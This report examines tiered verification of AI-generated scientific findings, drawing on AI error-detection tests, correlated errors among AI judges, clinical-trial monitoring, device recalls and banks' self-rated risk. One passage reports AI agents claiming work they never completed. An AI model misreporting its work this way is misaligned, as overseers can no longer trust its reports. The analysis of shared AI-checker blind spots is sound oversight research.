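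Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. But detection rates differed by about 50 percentage points among three leading models given the same instructions, and two small models trained for reviewing found under 3% of the errors. A rule that required only "AI review" would let a claimant choose a checker that finds almost nothing. The regime should name the acceptable systems or require a minimum score on errors the claimant has not seen.

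Planted errors may not resemble real ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, warns that planted errors in mathematics can be unnatural and that models often confuse serious errors with harmless typos. Litvak also points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. The tests suggest that AI is now a useful checker, but a 71% detection rate on planted errors does not mean that a paper that passes has had 71% of its errors removed.

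False alarms can also take up hours of expert time, even when the check itself costs little. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. But when authors used Google's tool before submitting to two conferences, only 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual, although over 90% found it helpful. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed ten papers at 30 cents each and made 512 comments, but nobody checked how many were right. When Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers, the work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, an expert would need about eight hours to assess GPT-5.5's comments on one paper.

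### Shared errors among AI checkers

Adding a second AI reviewer contributes less new criticism than adding a second person, because even different models often raise the same points. Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The best AI reviewer's criticisms met scientists' standards for correctness, importance and evidence 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer. But criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, while those from different human reviewers overlapped 3% of the time.

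Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two responses. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the panel provides about as much statistical information as this many independent judges:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten judges based on small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. Two independent judges that were each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.6% of cases, but the leading models were wrong together in about 5% of cases, 7.7 times as often.

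Using a model from another company may not make a check much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as models from one company. Using a model with a different design may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

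Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

Choosing between two responses is a much simpler task than checking a paper, so these exact numbers may not carry over. The general problem probably does, and it affects approvals more than objections. If one of ten AI reviewers finds a sign error, a person can confirm it even if the other nine missed it. This is why pooling raised Litvak's total from 71 to 93. If all ten find nothing, they may share a blind spot, and a laboratory that counts this as ten separate approvals will be badly overconfident.

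Mo raises the more basic objection that AI-generated verification needs verification just as AI-generated science does, so the chain has to end with human judgment. But it can also end with an experiment or a proof checker, neither of which depends on an AI model's opinion. Tools that provide this kind of evidence also help AI models find errors. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 55% of the planted mathematical errors by reading alone, and 71% when it could also run code and use computer algebra. In the same papers, Skepthical, which always opens the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

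It seems reasonable to let AI perform the checks in the lower tiers and to take its objections seriously in every tier. In the top tier, an AI model's approval should count only to the extent that others can confirm its basis, for example by rerunning a program. Otherwise, the finding still needs a qualified person's review or a new experiment.

### Two proposals for assigning checks to tiers

Besides the three depths of review, Mo's proposal sets checkpoints where an agent must stop until a person has reviewed its work. For example, an agent would stop when it moves from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, or after a set number of experiments. Unusual results or low confidence would also trigger a review. Stopping early prevents an agent from building weeks of work on a mistake. The confidence trigger looks weakest, because an agent that is confidently wrong would carry on.

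The deepest review in this scheme is human evaluation, which can be done without new data or a separate analysis, so it is not enough for a claim that a drug is safe. Mo accepts that each discipline will need its own version, and an experimental field would probably have to add reanalysis and replication as levels above the three depths of review.

*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes "verification cascades", in which a claim's status depends on how deeply people have verified it. AI-generated claims would start as provisional knowledge and change status when they met explicit conditions. Prediction markets, statistical thresholds and searches for anomalies would help decide which claims to verify first.

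Showing how each finding has been verified would help when it has many unknown users. A teacher could use a protein structure that had passed only automated tests, and a drug company could see that nobody had confirmed it in a laboratory. Prediction markets are harder to rely on. They pay traders only when someone settles whether a claim is true, so a market on thousands of claims that nobody will ever check has no obvious way to pay out.

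### The US Peer Review Bulletin

The closest working precedent for tiered checking of findings is the Peer Review Bulletin, issued in December 2004 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. *M-05-03, Peer Review* (Bolten, 2004) introduced it to agencies as government-wide guidance on the peer review of government science documents. Most of the bulletin's requirements took effect for information that agencies released from 16 June 2005 (OMB, 2005).

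The Bulletin sets two levels of peer review requirements. Influential scientific information needs peer review, but the agency can choose the form after weighing costs and benefits. Highly influential scientific assessments, which typically combine many studies to evaluate what is known, must meet stricter minimum requirements. COGR, an association of research institutions, noted that an assessment could qualify as highly influential if its potential impact exceeded $500 million in any year, or for other reasons such as being novel or controversial.

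These criteria roughly match the checking rule. The $500 million threshold is a rough measure of the loss *L*, and novelty and controversy are signs that the chance of error *p* may be high. But the checking rule multiplies *p* by *L*, while under the Bulletin meeting any one criterion is enough. A novel assessment can therefore get strict review even if little depends on it, which wastes some effort but protects against underestimating the stakes.

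The independence requirement is also stricter at the higher level. The Bulletin generally bars an agency's own scientists from reviewing its highly influential assessments, with a rare exception for a scientist from another agency in the same department whose essential expertise is unavailable elsewhere. This rule addresses loyalty to the agency, but it doesn't require reviewers to use methods or assumptions different from those in the assessment. Both levels require only peer review, so even an assessment with a potential impact of $500 million does not automatically need a reanalysis or a replication.

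OMB exempts time-sensitive health and safety decisions from review so that urgent findings are not delayed. This is sensible when people could die waiting, but a mistake in these decisions could also do serious harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* lists further exemptions, including national security information and routine statistics, from a revised draft that OMB later changed only slightly. Under that draft, OMB also kept considerable power to decide what counts as highly influential and to approve alternative procedures, so an agency did not have the final say on its own tier.

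The Bulletin still appears to be in force. In July 2026, the advocacy group WHN (2026) argued that OMB had to follow it when proposing a new rule. The US health department, HHS (2026), also reports complying with the Information Quality Act, the law behind the Bulletin.

Agencies might skip review when it is inconvenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* accuses the Environmental Protection Agency of using earlier peer reviews to justify a new risk calculation for formaldehyde while maintaining that the new calculation needed no review. The group campaigns against the administration's science policy, so this is one side of a dispute. If the account is right, the agency exempted its own finding from an independent check.

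## Errors that lower tiers let through and pass on

A regime that checks most findings lightly will miss some errors that strict checks would catch. The harm depends on how many more errors it misses and on whether those errors spread beyond harmless uses. No randomised experiment appears to have compared light and strict checks on AI-generated findings, but some have compared them for the conduct of clinical trials.

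### Light and intensive monitoring in clinical trials

A clinical trial often runs at dozens of hospitals and clinics, known as sites. Its organisers traditionally send monitors to each site to compare the figures in the trial database with patients' medical records. In risk-adapted monitoring, a tiered alternative, the organisers rate the trial's risk in advance. If it is low, monitors visit less often and check only part of the data.

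*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) tested whether risk-adapted monitoring lets more errors through. The experiment, ADAMON, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 non-commercial trials to one approach or the other. At extensively monitored sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they visited each site in a low-risk trial once, confirmed that the patients recruited so far existed and had consented, and checked other key data for at least 20% of them. They visited sites in intermediate-risk trials more often, especially those with noticeable problems.

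Auditors who did not know which approach a site had received then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They looked for serious uncorrected errors, such as enrolling an ineligible patient or failing to report a serious adverse event. They found at least one such error for 64.2% of patients at intensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the others. After accounting for differences between trials and sites, the two approaches performed about equally well. Intensive monitoring could plausibly have reduced the share of patients with serious errors by 8.2 percentage points at most, and it took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

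The extra hours achieved so little partly because many of the errors could no longer be corrected by the time a monitor saw them. In 95 cases, staff had never measured an outcome the trial required, and comparing data with medical records cannot recover a missing measurement.

The results for serious adverse events are less reassuring. Sites with intensive monitoring left 23 unreported, or about 3 per 100 audited patients, while sites with risk-adapted monitoring left 50 unreported, or about 6 per 100. These raw counts do not account for differences between the trials. An unreported serious adverse event can hide a danger of the treatment, but ADAMON's main measure gives it the same weight as an undated signature on a consent form. Two groups of sites can therefore have similar totals even if one has more of the errors that matter most.

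A French experiment, OPTIMON, had a less favourable result. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022) reports that OPTIMON randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies and analysed 759 participants. Serious errors remained for 40% of participants under risk-adapted monitoring and 34% under intensive monitoring. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a relative difference of 11% in the share of participants without serious errors. They estimated a difference of 8%, but the data were compatible with one as large as 22%, so they could not conclude that risk-adapted monitoring was good enough. In particular, it missed more ineligible participants (12% against 6%).

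*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) tested whether on-site monitoring visits added anything to the other checks in START, a trial of HIV treatment. The study randomly assigned 99 sites to a yearly visit and 97 to none. Staff at all the sites checked their own records twice a year, and a central team reviewed the incoming data.

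| Experiment | Participants | Serious errors, lighter checking | Serious errors, heavier checking | Cost of heavier checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | 1,618 | 59.2% | 64.2% | 2.7 times the hours on site |
| OPTIMON | 759 | 40% | 34% | 2.7 to 3.4 times as much |
| START | 4,371 | 3.8% | 6.4% | About $2 million extra |

The START figure includes only errors that somebody found, so a higher figure favours the visits, whereas the ADAMON and OPTIMON figures count errors that remained after monitoring. If the unvisited START sites had the same true error rate as the visited ones, the visits found serious errors in about 55 participants that would otherwise have been missed, at a cost of about $37,000 per affected participant. Consent problems were the most common type. Wyman Engen and colleagues conclude that the visits had limited value for the trial.

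Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines ADAMON and OPTIMON and concludes with moderate certainty that risk-adapted monitoring is no worse. It estimates that patients under the lighter approach were 1.03 times as likely to have a serious error, with a plausible range of 0.81 to 1.33. "No worse" seems generous, since the top of that range would mean a third more patients with serious errors. A fairer conclusion is that lighter monitoring saved a lot of work and that nobody has shown that it lets through many more errors overall.

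### How far this applies to AI-generated findings

ADAMON is relevant to the lower tiers because it excluded high-risk trials, which would have received almost full monitoring under either approach. It suggests that an institute can check low-risk work much less without a large rise in errors, if the light check covers the right things.

Decades of experience had taught trial monitors to check consent, eligibility, outcomes and adverse events. Nobody has a comparable list for AI-generated findings, and a new model may make mistakes that its predecessors did not. The light monitoring was also more intensive than would be practical in most lower tiers, since a monitor still visited each site in person.

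The trials also had mostly honest staff. Monitors in START found no fabricated or altered data, so the experiment can't show whether fewer visits would let fabrication through. This matters because AI agents can claim work they never completed, even if no person intends to deceive. That happened in about half of the papers in the earlier test of unsupervised agents. A light check that accepts the agent's records without verifying them would probably miss many such claims.

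A fault in a popular AI model can affect thousands of findings at once, whereas mistakes by one hospital's staff mostly affect that hospital's patients. None of the experiments measured how errors spread from one piece of research to another, and ADAMON did not test whether the errors its auditors found had changed any trial's conclusion.

Low-stakes work may contain more errors than high-stakes work. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies and found fewer problems in those with a high risk rating, probably because people plan such studies more carefully. If AI-generated findings follow the same pattern, an institute that uses its top-tier error rate to estimate the rate in lower tiers will underestimate it.

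### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Device recalls provide observational evidence about products in use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with FDA recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate for all devices that used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer compares its device with an earlier one. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause.

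Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. The share was 40% for private companies, 77.7% for established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public companies. But these figures mean little without the share among devices in general. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, provide the numbers for that comparison, from 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024:

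| Clinical performance study | Share of all 903 devices | Share of the 43 recalled devices | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 56% | 30% | 2.6% |
| None | 24% | 40% | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 20% | 30% | 7.2% |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found a similar gap after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but they did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. In the data from Ren and colleagues, the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for this and other features, they estimated that a typical combined device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Skipping clinical validation may well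 lead to more recalls, but these studies leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

Recalls are also a poor measure of missed errors. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices with premarket approval, the strictest route, had a 32.0% chance of recall within nine years, compared with 12.6% for 510(k) devices. The devices that need strict review are more dangerous to begin with, and people probably watch them more closely, so the higher recall rate presumably doesn't mean that strict review makes devices worse.

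An AI-enabled device can also be wrong for years without a recall if nobody compares what happens to patients with and without it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. An institute that judged its lower tiers by counting retractions would have the same problem, because a low count could mean either that few findings are wrong or that nobody has checked them.

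### How a minor error reaches an important decision

Errors spread most obviously through reuse. Biologists share cell lines, populations of cells that descend from one sample and keep growing in the laboratory. Sometimes a fast-growing line contaminates another and replaces it. The best-known example is HeLa, which came from a patient with cervical cancer in 1951. A laboratory can then spend years studying cervical cancer cells while believing they came from some other organ.

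Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched the literature for articles that used cell lines other researchers had already shown to be misidentified. They found 32,755, and estimated that half a million other papers cited those articles. The problem was not shrinking, although scientists had known about it for decades.

Many of these papers are probably still right, because some experiments would give the same result in almost any human cell and authors often cite work without relying on it. Even so, there are about 15 citing papers for every affected article. A DNA test can reveal a misidentified cell line, but anyone who chose the level of checking based only on the consequences for the first laboratory's experiment would have ignored most of the possible harm.

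Errors can also accumulate when a decision depends on many findings that each seem too minor to check. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten findings, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and fails if any one of them is wrong. If the errors are independent, the conclusion has a 40% chance of failing. An automated check that catches 30% of the errors lowers the chance of failure only to 30%, while a strict check that catches 80% lowers it to about 10%.

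Small inaccuracies can compound in the same way. If officials calculate a safety limit by multiplying five estimates, and each is 10% too high, the limit will be 61% too high. Random inaccuracies would partly cancel out, but estimates from a single AI model may all err in the same direction.

The third route is inherited trust, in which people accept a new claim because it resembles or builds on one they already accept. The 510(k) pathway relies on trust in the predicate, the earlier device to which a new device is compared. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) points out that the predicate can even be a device under a Class I recall, the category for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. New devices with such a predicate were about six times as likely as similar devices to have a Class I recall of their own, according to the National Center for Health Research's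 *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*.

The FDA responded that there had been fewer than 150 such recalls in five years, while more than 120,000 devices had gone through the pathway. The absolute risk is indeed low. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* put the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% for 510(k) devices. Six times that is about 5%, close to the 5.8% for devices with premarket approval. If the comparison holds, a device with a recalled predicate is about as likely to have a dangerous fault as the devices the FDA reviews most strictly.

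*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) examined recalls of all kinds among more than 35,000 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. A device that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had about an 81% higher chance of recall than one whose predicates had none, according to the University of Minnesota. Citing several predicates was itself associated with more recalls, as Medical Xpress reported in *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), perhaps because features that are safe separately can be unsafe together. These associations don't prove that a fault passed from one device to the next, since a device and its predicate may both belong to a risky type of product.

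Trust in one device can pass to many generations of its descendants. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. One, on sale before the 1976 device law, had 183. The FDA's public records contained no clinical data for any of the 11.

An AI-generated finding could follow a similar path. Suppose an AI system misreads a toxicity value in an old paper. The value passes an automated check and enters a public database. A university trains a model on the database, and a water authority uses the model to set a limit for drinking water. The authority may review the model thoroughly without learning that one of its most important inputs had only an automated check.

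### Recording what each finding depends on

The authority could find the weak input if each finding came with a record of the earlier findings it relies on. Mo proposes that research software record these links automatically and, whenever a dataset or result changes, flag everything that depends on it for review. To be useful in a tiered regime, the record would also need to show which checks each earlier finding had passed and whether the new finding would fail without that earlier one.

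That last detail matters because ordinary citations would trigger far too many alerts. Spending ten minutes on a warning for each of the half a million papers in the cell-line case would take about 83,000 hours, mostly on papers that never depended on the cells' identity.

Mo acknowledges that detailed records cost money for infrastructure and storage and take up researchers' time. Claimants could reasonably pay to record their own dependencies, since their software already has most of the information. A shared register connecting the records would benefit everyone, so no single laboratory has much reason to fund it, and research funders or publishers would probably have to.

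### Moving a finding when its use changes

A dependency record only helps if people act on it. Reclassification means moving a finding to another tier after its first assignment, and a regime could require it when:

- someone wants to use the finding where an error would be more costly or impossible to reverse
- enough people rely on the finding to make a shared check worth its cost
- an earlier finding that it depends on turns out to be wrong
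- new tests show that the model behind it makes more errors than people had assumed

Clinical trials offer some evidence about how well such triggers work. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* describes TEMPER, in which monitors visited 42 pairs of sites. One site in each pair had triggered warnings in the central data, such as too many errors of a certain type, and the other was similar but had too few warnings to prompt a visit. According to Klatte, monitors found new serious problems at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, so the warnings barely distinguished the two groups. In a planned separate analysis that left out paperwork about renewing patients' consent, the figures were 86% and 60%. In a smaller study, 11 of 12 flagged sites had serious problems, compared with two of nine others.

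Triggers therefore seem useful for deciding where to look first, but a finding that sets off no warning may still be wrong. Triggers also depend on someone noticing the event. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest a rule for devices that doesn't depend on this, under which a clearance expires unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. A finding could similarly lose its approval for important uses after a few years unless someone had confirmed it.

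Whoever wants to put a finding to a more dangerous use should pay for the new check, since they expect to gain from that use. When a finding moves up a tier because it has become popular, the database operator could pay and recover the money from users. It is harder to decide who should pay to recheck work that relied on an earlier error. Charging the original claimant would discourage people from admitting mistakes, and a university group could not pay for rechecking thousands of later papers. Public funders would probably have to cover most of the cost.

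### Checking at the point of decision

Another approach puts the duty to verify on whoever makes a high-stakes decision. Before acting, a company or regulator would list the findings that could change its decision, trace each one back to its evidence, and strictly check any evidence that had not already passed a strict check. Nobody would have to forecast how people will use a finding, or run strict checks on findings that never affect an important decision.

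Suppose a company's decision depends on the ten findings in the earlier calculation, and a wrong decision would cost $10 million. Strict checks at $20,000 each would cost $200,000 and reduce the chance of a wrong decision from 40% to about 10%, preventing about $3 million in losses on average. The company has a strong reason to pay for the checks if it would bear the loss itself. If patients or residents would bear the loss, a regulator would have to require the checks. Two companies that rely on the same finding might each pay to check it, unless the first had to publish its result.

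The main drawback is that the checks come late. If one of the ten findings needs a two-year experiment, the company may be tempted to go ahead without it, especially after spending heavily on the project. Late checks also don't protect individual shoppers, so publishers and databases would still have to check findings that reach the public directly.

### Sampling the lowest tier

Some findings will never trigger a reclassification or affect a major decision. An institute can still apply the strict check to a random sample of them to test the error rate it assumed when it decided to check them lightly.

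In ADAMON, monitors reported problems for 62.0% of the patients they checked under the intensive approach and 64.1% under the risk-adapted one, although they checked fewer than half as many patients under the risk-adapted approach. Brosteanu and colleagues conclude that checking only some patients seems enough to detect systematic problems.

The institute in the earlier example had 950 routine findings and assumed that 5% were wrong. If it runs the $20,000 check, which catches 80% of errors, on 20 of them, it should find about one error. If half the findings were wrong, it would find about eight. A sample of 20 can therefore reveal a very high error rate, at a cost of $400,000. Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one would take around 200 checks and cost $4 million, more than the $1.9 million in losses that strict checks on all the routine findings would prevent. The institute would do better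 to check a few findings each month and combine the results, as long as it starts a new count whenever the AI model changes.

No claimant has a reason to volunteer for a random check, so whoever runs the tiers has to pay for the sample or charge all claimants for it. Dividing the cost of the 20 sampled checks among all 950 routine findings would add about $420 to each, slightly less than the $500 automated check.

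## Under-classification where the regulated party does the sorting

In most tiered schemes, whoever would have to pay for a strict check also makes the first choice of tier. A drug company rates the risk of its own AI model for the FDA, a European manufacturer classifies its own device, and a provider decides whether Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts its system. This is practical because claimants know their own work best and a regulator that classified everything itself would need far more staff. But a claimant can save months of work by choosing too low a tier. Banks, an aircraft manufacturer and university researchers have rated their own risks, with mixed results.

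### Five ways to reach a lower tier

Suppose a company's AI system reviews published data and concludes that a new food preservative is safe at 50 milligrams a day. An error could make about a thousand people ill, so the finding belongs in the top tier, which requires a year-long laboratory study. The company would like to avoid the delay.

The company could narrow the stated use. If it writes that the finding will only help it choose which preservatives to study next, the consequence of an error looks small. Its sales staff can still show the finding to food manufacturers a month later.

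It could also split the claim into five: how much of the preservative people would eat, how much the gut absorbs, how fast the liver breaks it down, what dose damages cells, and how doses for cells translate into doses for people. Each looks like a minor technical result that needs only an automated check. Their small chances of error add up, as in the earlier example of ten findings, and nobody has strictly checked the conclusion they jointly support.

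A company can lower a finding's reliance score by adding a human reviewer. On California's draft scale, a severity of 4 and a reliance of 3 give a score of 12, which puts the finding in Tier 4 and requires independent verification. If a toxicologist signs off on the AI's output, the company could claim a reliance of 2, which lowers the score to 8 and moves the finding to Tier 3, even if the toxicologist approves forty such reports a day without opening the data. Such a reviewer would not count under the draft, but a company that classifies its own findings also decides whether its reviewer qualifies.

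Thresholds give companies an incentive to adjust their estimates slightly. Suppose the top tier starts at a loss of $500,000. The company first estimates that an error would make 1,200 people ill at a cost of $500 each, or $600,000. If it assumes 950 people instead, the loss comes to $475,000 and the finding drops a tier. Both figures are guesses, so an outsider would struggle to prove that the lower one is dishonest.

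The company could also shop for a lenient assessor by asking three consultants to classify the finding and submitting only the lowest rating. If each consultant has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating such a finding too low, and their mistakes are independent, the company has a 49% chance of getting at least one rating that is too low without anyone lying.

Most of these steps can also be innocent. A company may intend only the narrow use, and scientists often publish a large result in parts. A low rating is therefore poor evidence of gaming unless there is something to compare it with.

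### German banks and their own risk models

In banking, researchers can compare the risk a bank reports for a loan with what later happened to that loan. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks find capital expensive, so they prefer to hold less of it.

The first Basel agreement, a set of international banking rules from 1988, sorted loans into broad groups, much as device law sorts products. Almost every corporate loan counted in full toward the amount of capital a bank needed, however safe the borrower. The second agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own model instead. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts this estimate into a risk weight, the percentage of the loan that counts toward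 the capital requirement.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) studied the change using the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the new approach, but they held about half of the loans. These banks switched one portfolio at a time, and each model needed the supervisor's approval. To get approval, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model's predictions were neither too high nor too low.

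Because the banks moved to the new approach gradually, two of them could lend to the same firm in the same year under different rules. For a loan already under the new approach, a lower estimate of the firm's chance of default reduced the bank's capital requirement. For a loan still awaiting approval for that approach, the bank also reported an estimate, but it didn't affect the requirement. Since both banks were assessing the same firm, honest estimates should have been about equal on average.

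The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 45% lower than the others. They also understated actual defaults by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more than the others did, a large difference when only about 2% to 3% of loans defaulted each year. Estimates for loans awaiting approval had no significant average error.

The banks seem to have known about the extra risk, because they charged higher interest on these loans. Rates averaged 8.9% on loans under the new approach and 7.7% on the others, and a gap also appeared between loans to the same firm in the same year. However, Behn and colleagues had interest rates for only a small subset of loans, and a bank that faces little competition can charge high rates for reasons other than risk.

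They therefore ran another test, based on the shape of the formula. Lowering a default estimate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, while lowering one from 3% to 2.5% reduces it by only 8 points. If banks were understating risk to save capital, they would gain the most by doing so for their safest borrowers. Banks understated risk by about one percentage point more under the new approach for firms with below-median default estimates, but there was no significant difference for the other firms.

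The mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse where banks had more freedom, which counts against another explanation Behn and colleagues considered, that rigid rules had stopped banks from updating their models. Some banks could estimate only the chance of default, while others could also estimate how much they would lose in a default. The second group's loans had higher losses in every year and lower risk weights in every year but one. The published version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), adds that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain.

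These models had passed an accuracy test before any capital depended on them, yet their estimates were too low afterwards. A company with a good record of classifying its own AI-generated findings might likewise become less reliable once a lower tier saved it money.

### US banks that rate the same loan

When several U.S. banks share a large loan, regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan, using data from 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

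Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A core capital ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower went with default estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in default estimates between banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk weight by about a third.

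Banks short of capital might give low estimates for reasons other than gaming. Poor modelling is one possibility, but it should produce errors in both directions. A more relaxed attitude to risk in general would not easily explain why the pattern also appeared within the same bank over time. Banks might also join only the deals they feel optimistic about, but Plosser and Santos found an even stronger link with capital among new loans that a bank had arranged itself, where it had little choice about taking part.

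Plosser and Santos did not compare banks' estimates with actual defaults, so the lowest estimates could have been the right ones. Their results also conflict with those from Germany, where banks understated risk most for safe borrowers. In the United States, the link between banks' estimates and their capital was strongest for risky borrowers. Both studies explain their results with the same formula. Behn and colleagues reason that a bank gains most by lowering a safe borrower's estimate, and Plosser and Santos that a bank must lower a risky borrower's estimate further to gain as much. Either explanation could be right, but because the formula can account for opposite patterns, it is weaker evidence of gaming than it first appears.

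Much of the disagreement among banks is probably not deliberate. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the estimates of nine large US banks and also found wide differences. But only a few banks' default estimates were systematically high or low. Any gaming is therefore mixed with a lot of ordinary noise, which makes it hard to detect from a handful of loans.

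Having someone other than the bank assign the rating does not entirely solve the problem. Santos (2018) and co-authors found that, under rules based on credit ratings, banks with less capital chose shared loans with more systematic risk, meaning that the loans were more likely to lose value when the whole market did. When regulators treat everything with the same rating alike, a bank can pick the riskiest loans within each rating. An AI laboratory could similarly concentrate on findings within a tier whose errors the tier's automated check is most likely to miss.

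### How Boeing rated a hazard on the 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after faulty readings from an angle sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

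Aircraft manufacturers rate possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how thoroughly they must analyse the failure. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing reasoned that pilots would quickly notice the movement, could keep the aircraft level with the ordinary controls, and would follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

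Boeing had pilots test this in a simulator, which moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the test did not include the faulty sensor that caused the movement on the real flights. That sensor also triggered a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, but Boeing had seen evidence against them. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended activation and found the condition catastrophic. Boeing never gave this result to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a highly critical report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

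Because of the rating, Boeing did not have to do two kinds of analysis. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a dangerous event and trace the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a passage that AirInsight quotes, Indonesia's final accident report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), states that a failure needed these analyses only if it was rated hazardous or catastrophic.

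Either analysis might have highlighted that one bad sensor could activate MCAS. A Boeing employee asked about this weakness in December 2015, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. The rules required a thorough analysis only after someone had recognised the danger by other means. A system for verifying AI-generated findings would have the same gap if a quick first rating determined whether anyone looked closely enough to discover that the rating was wrong.

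MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, as the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and in March 2016 its managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds.

Boeing did reassess the redesign. According to the NTSB report, it had pilots evaluate the revised system in a simulator and kept the rating at major. But AirlineRatings reports that, according to the Indonesian investigators, Boeing never tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated activations. This seems to conflict with Boeing's statement to the NTSB that the tests covered movement up to the software's maximum authority. In any case, Boeing's hazard tests left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause.

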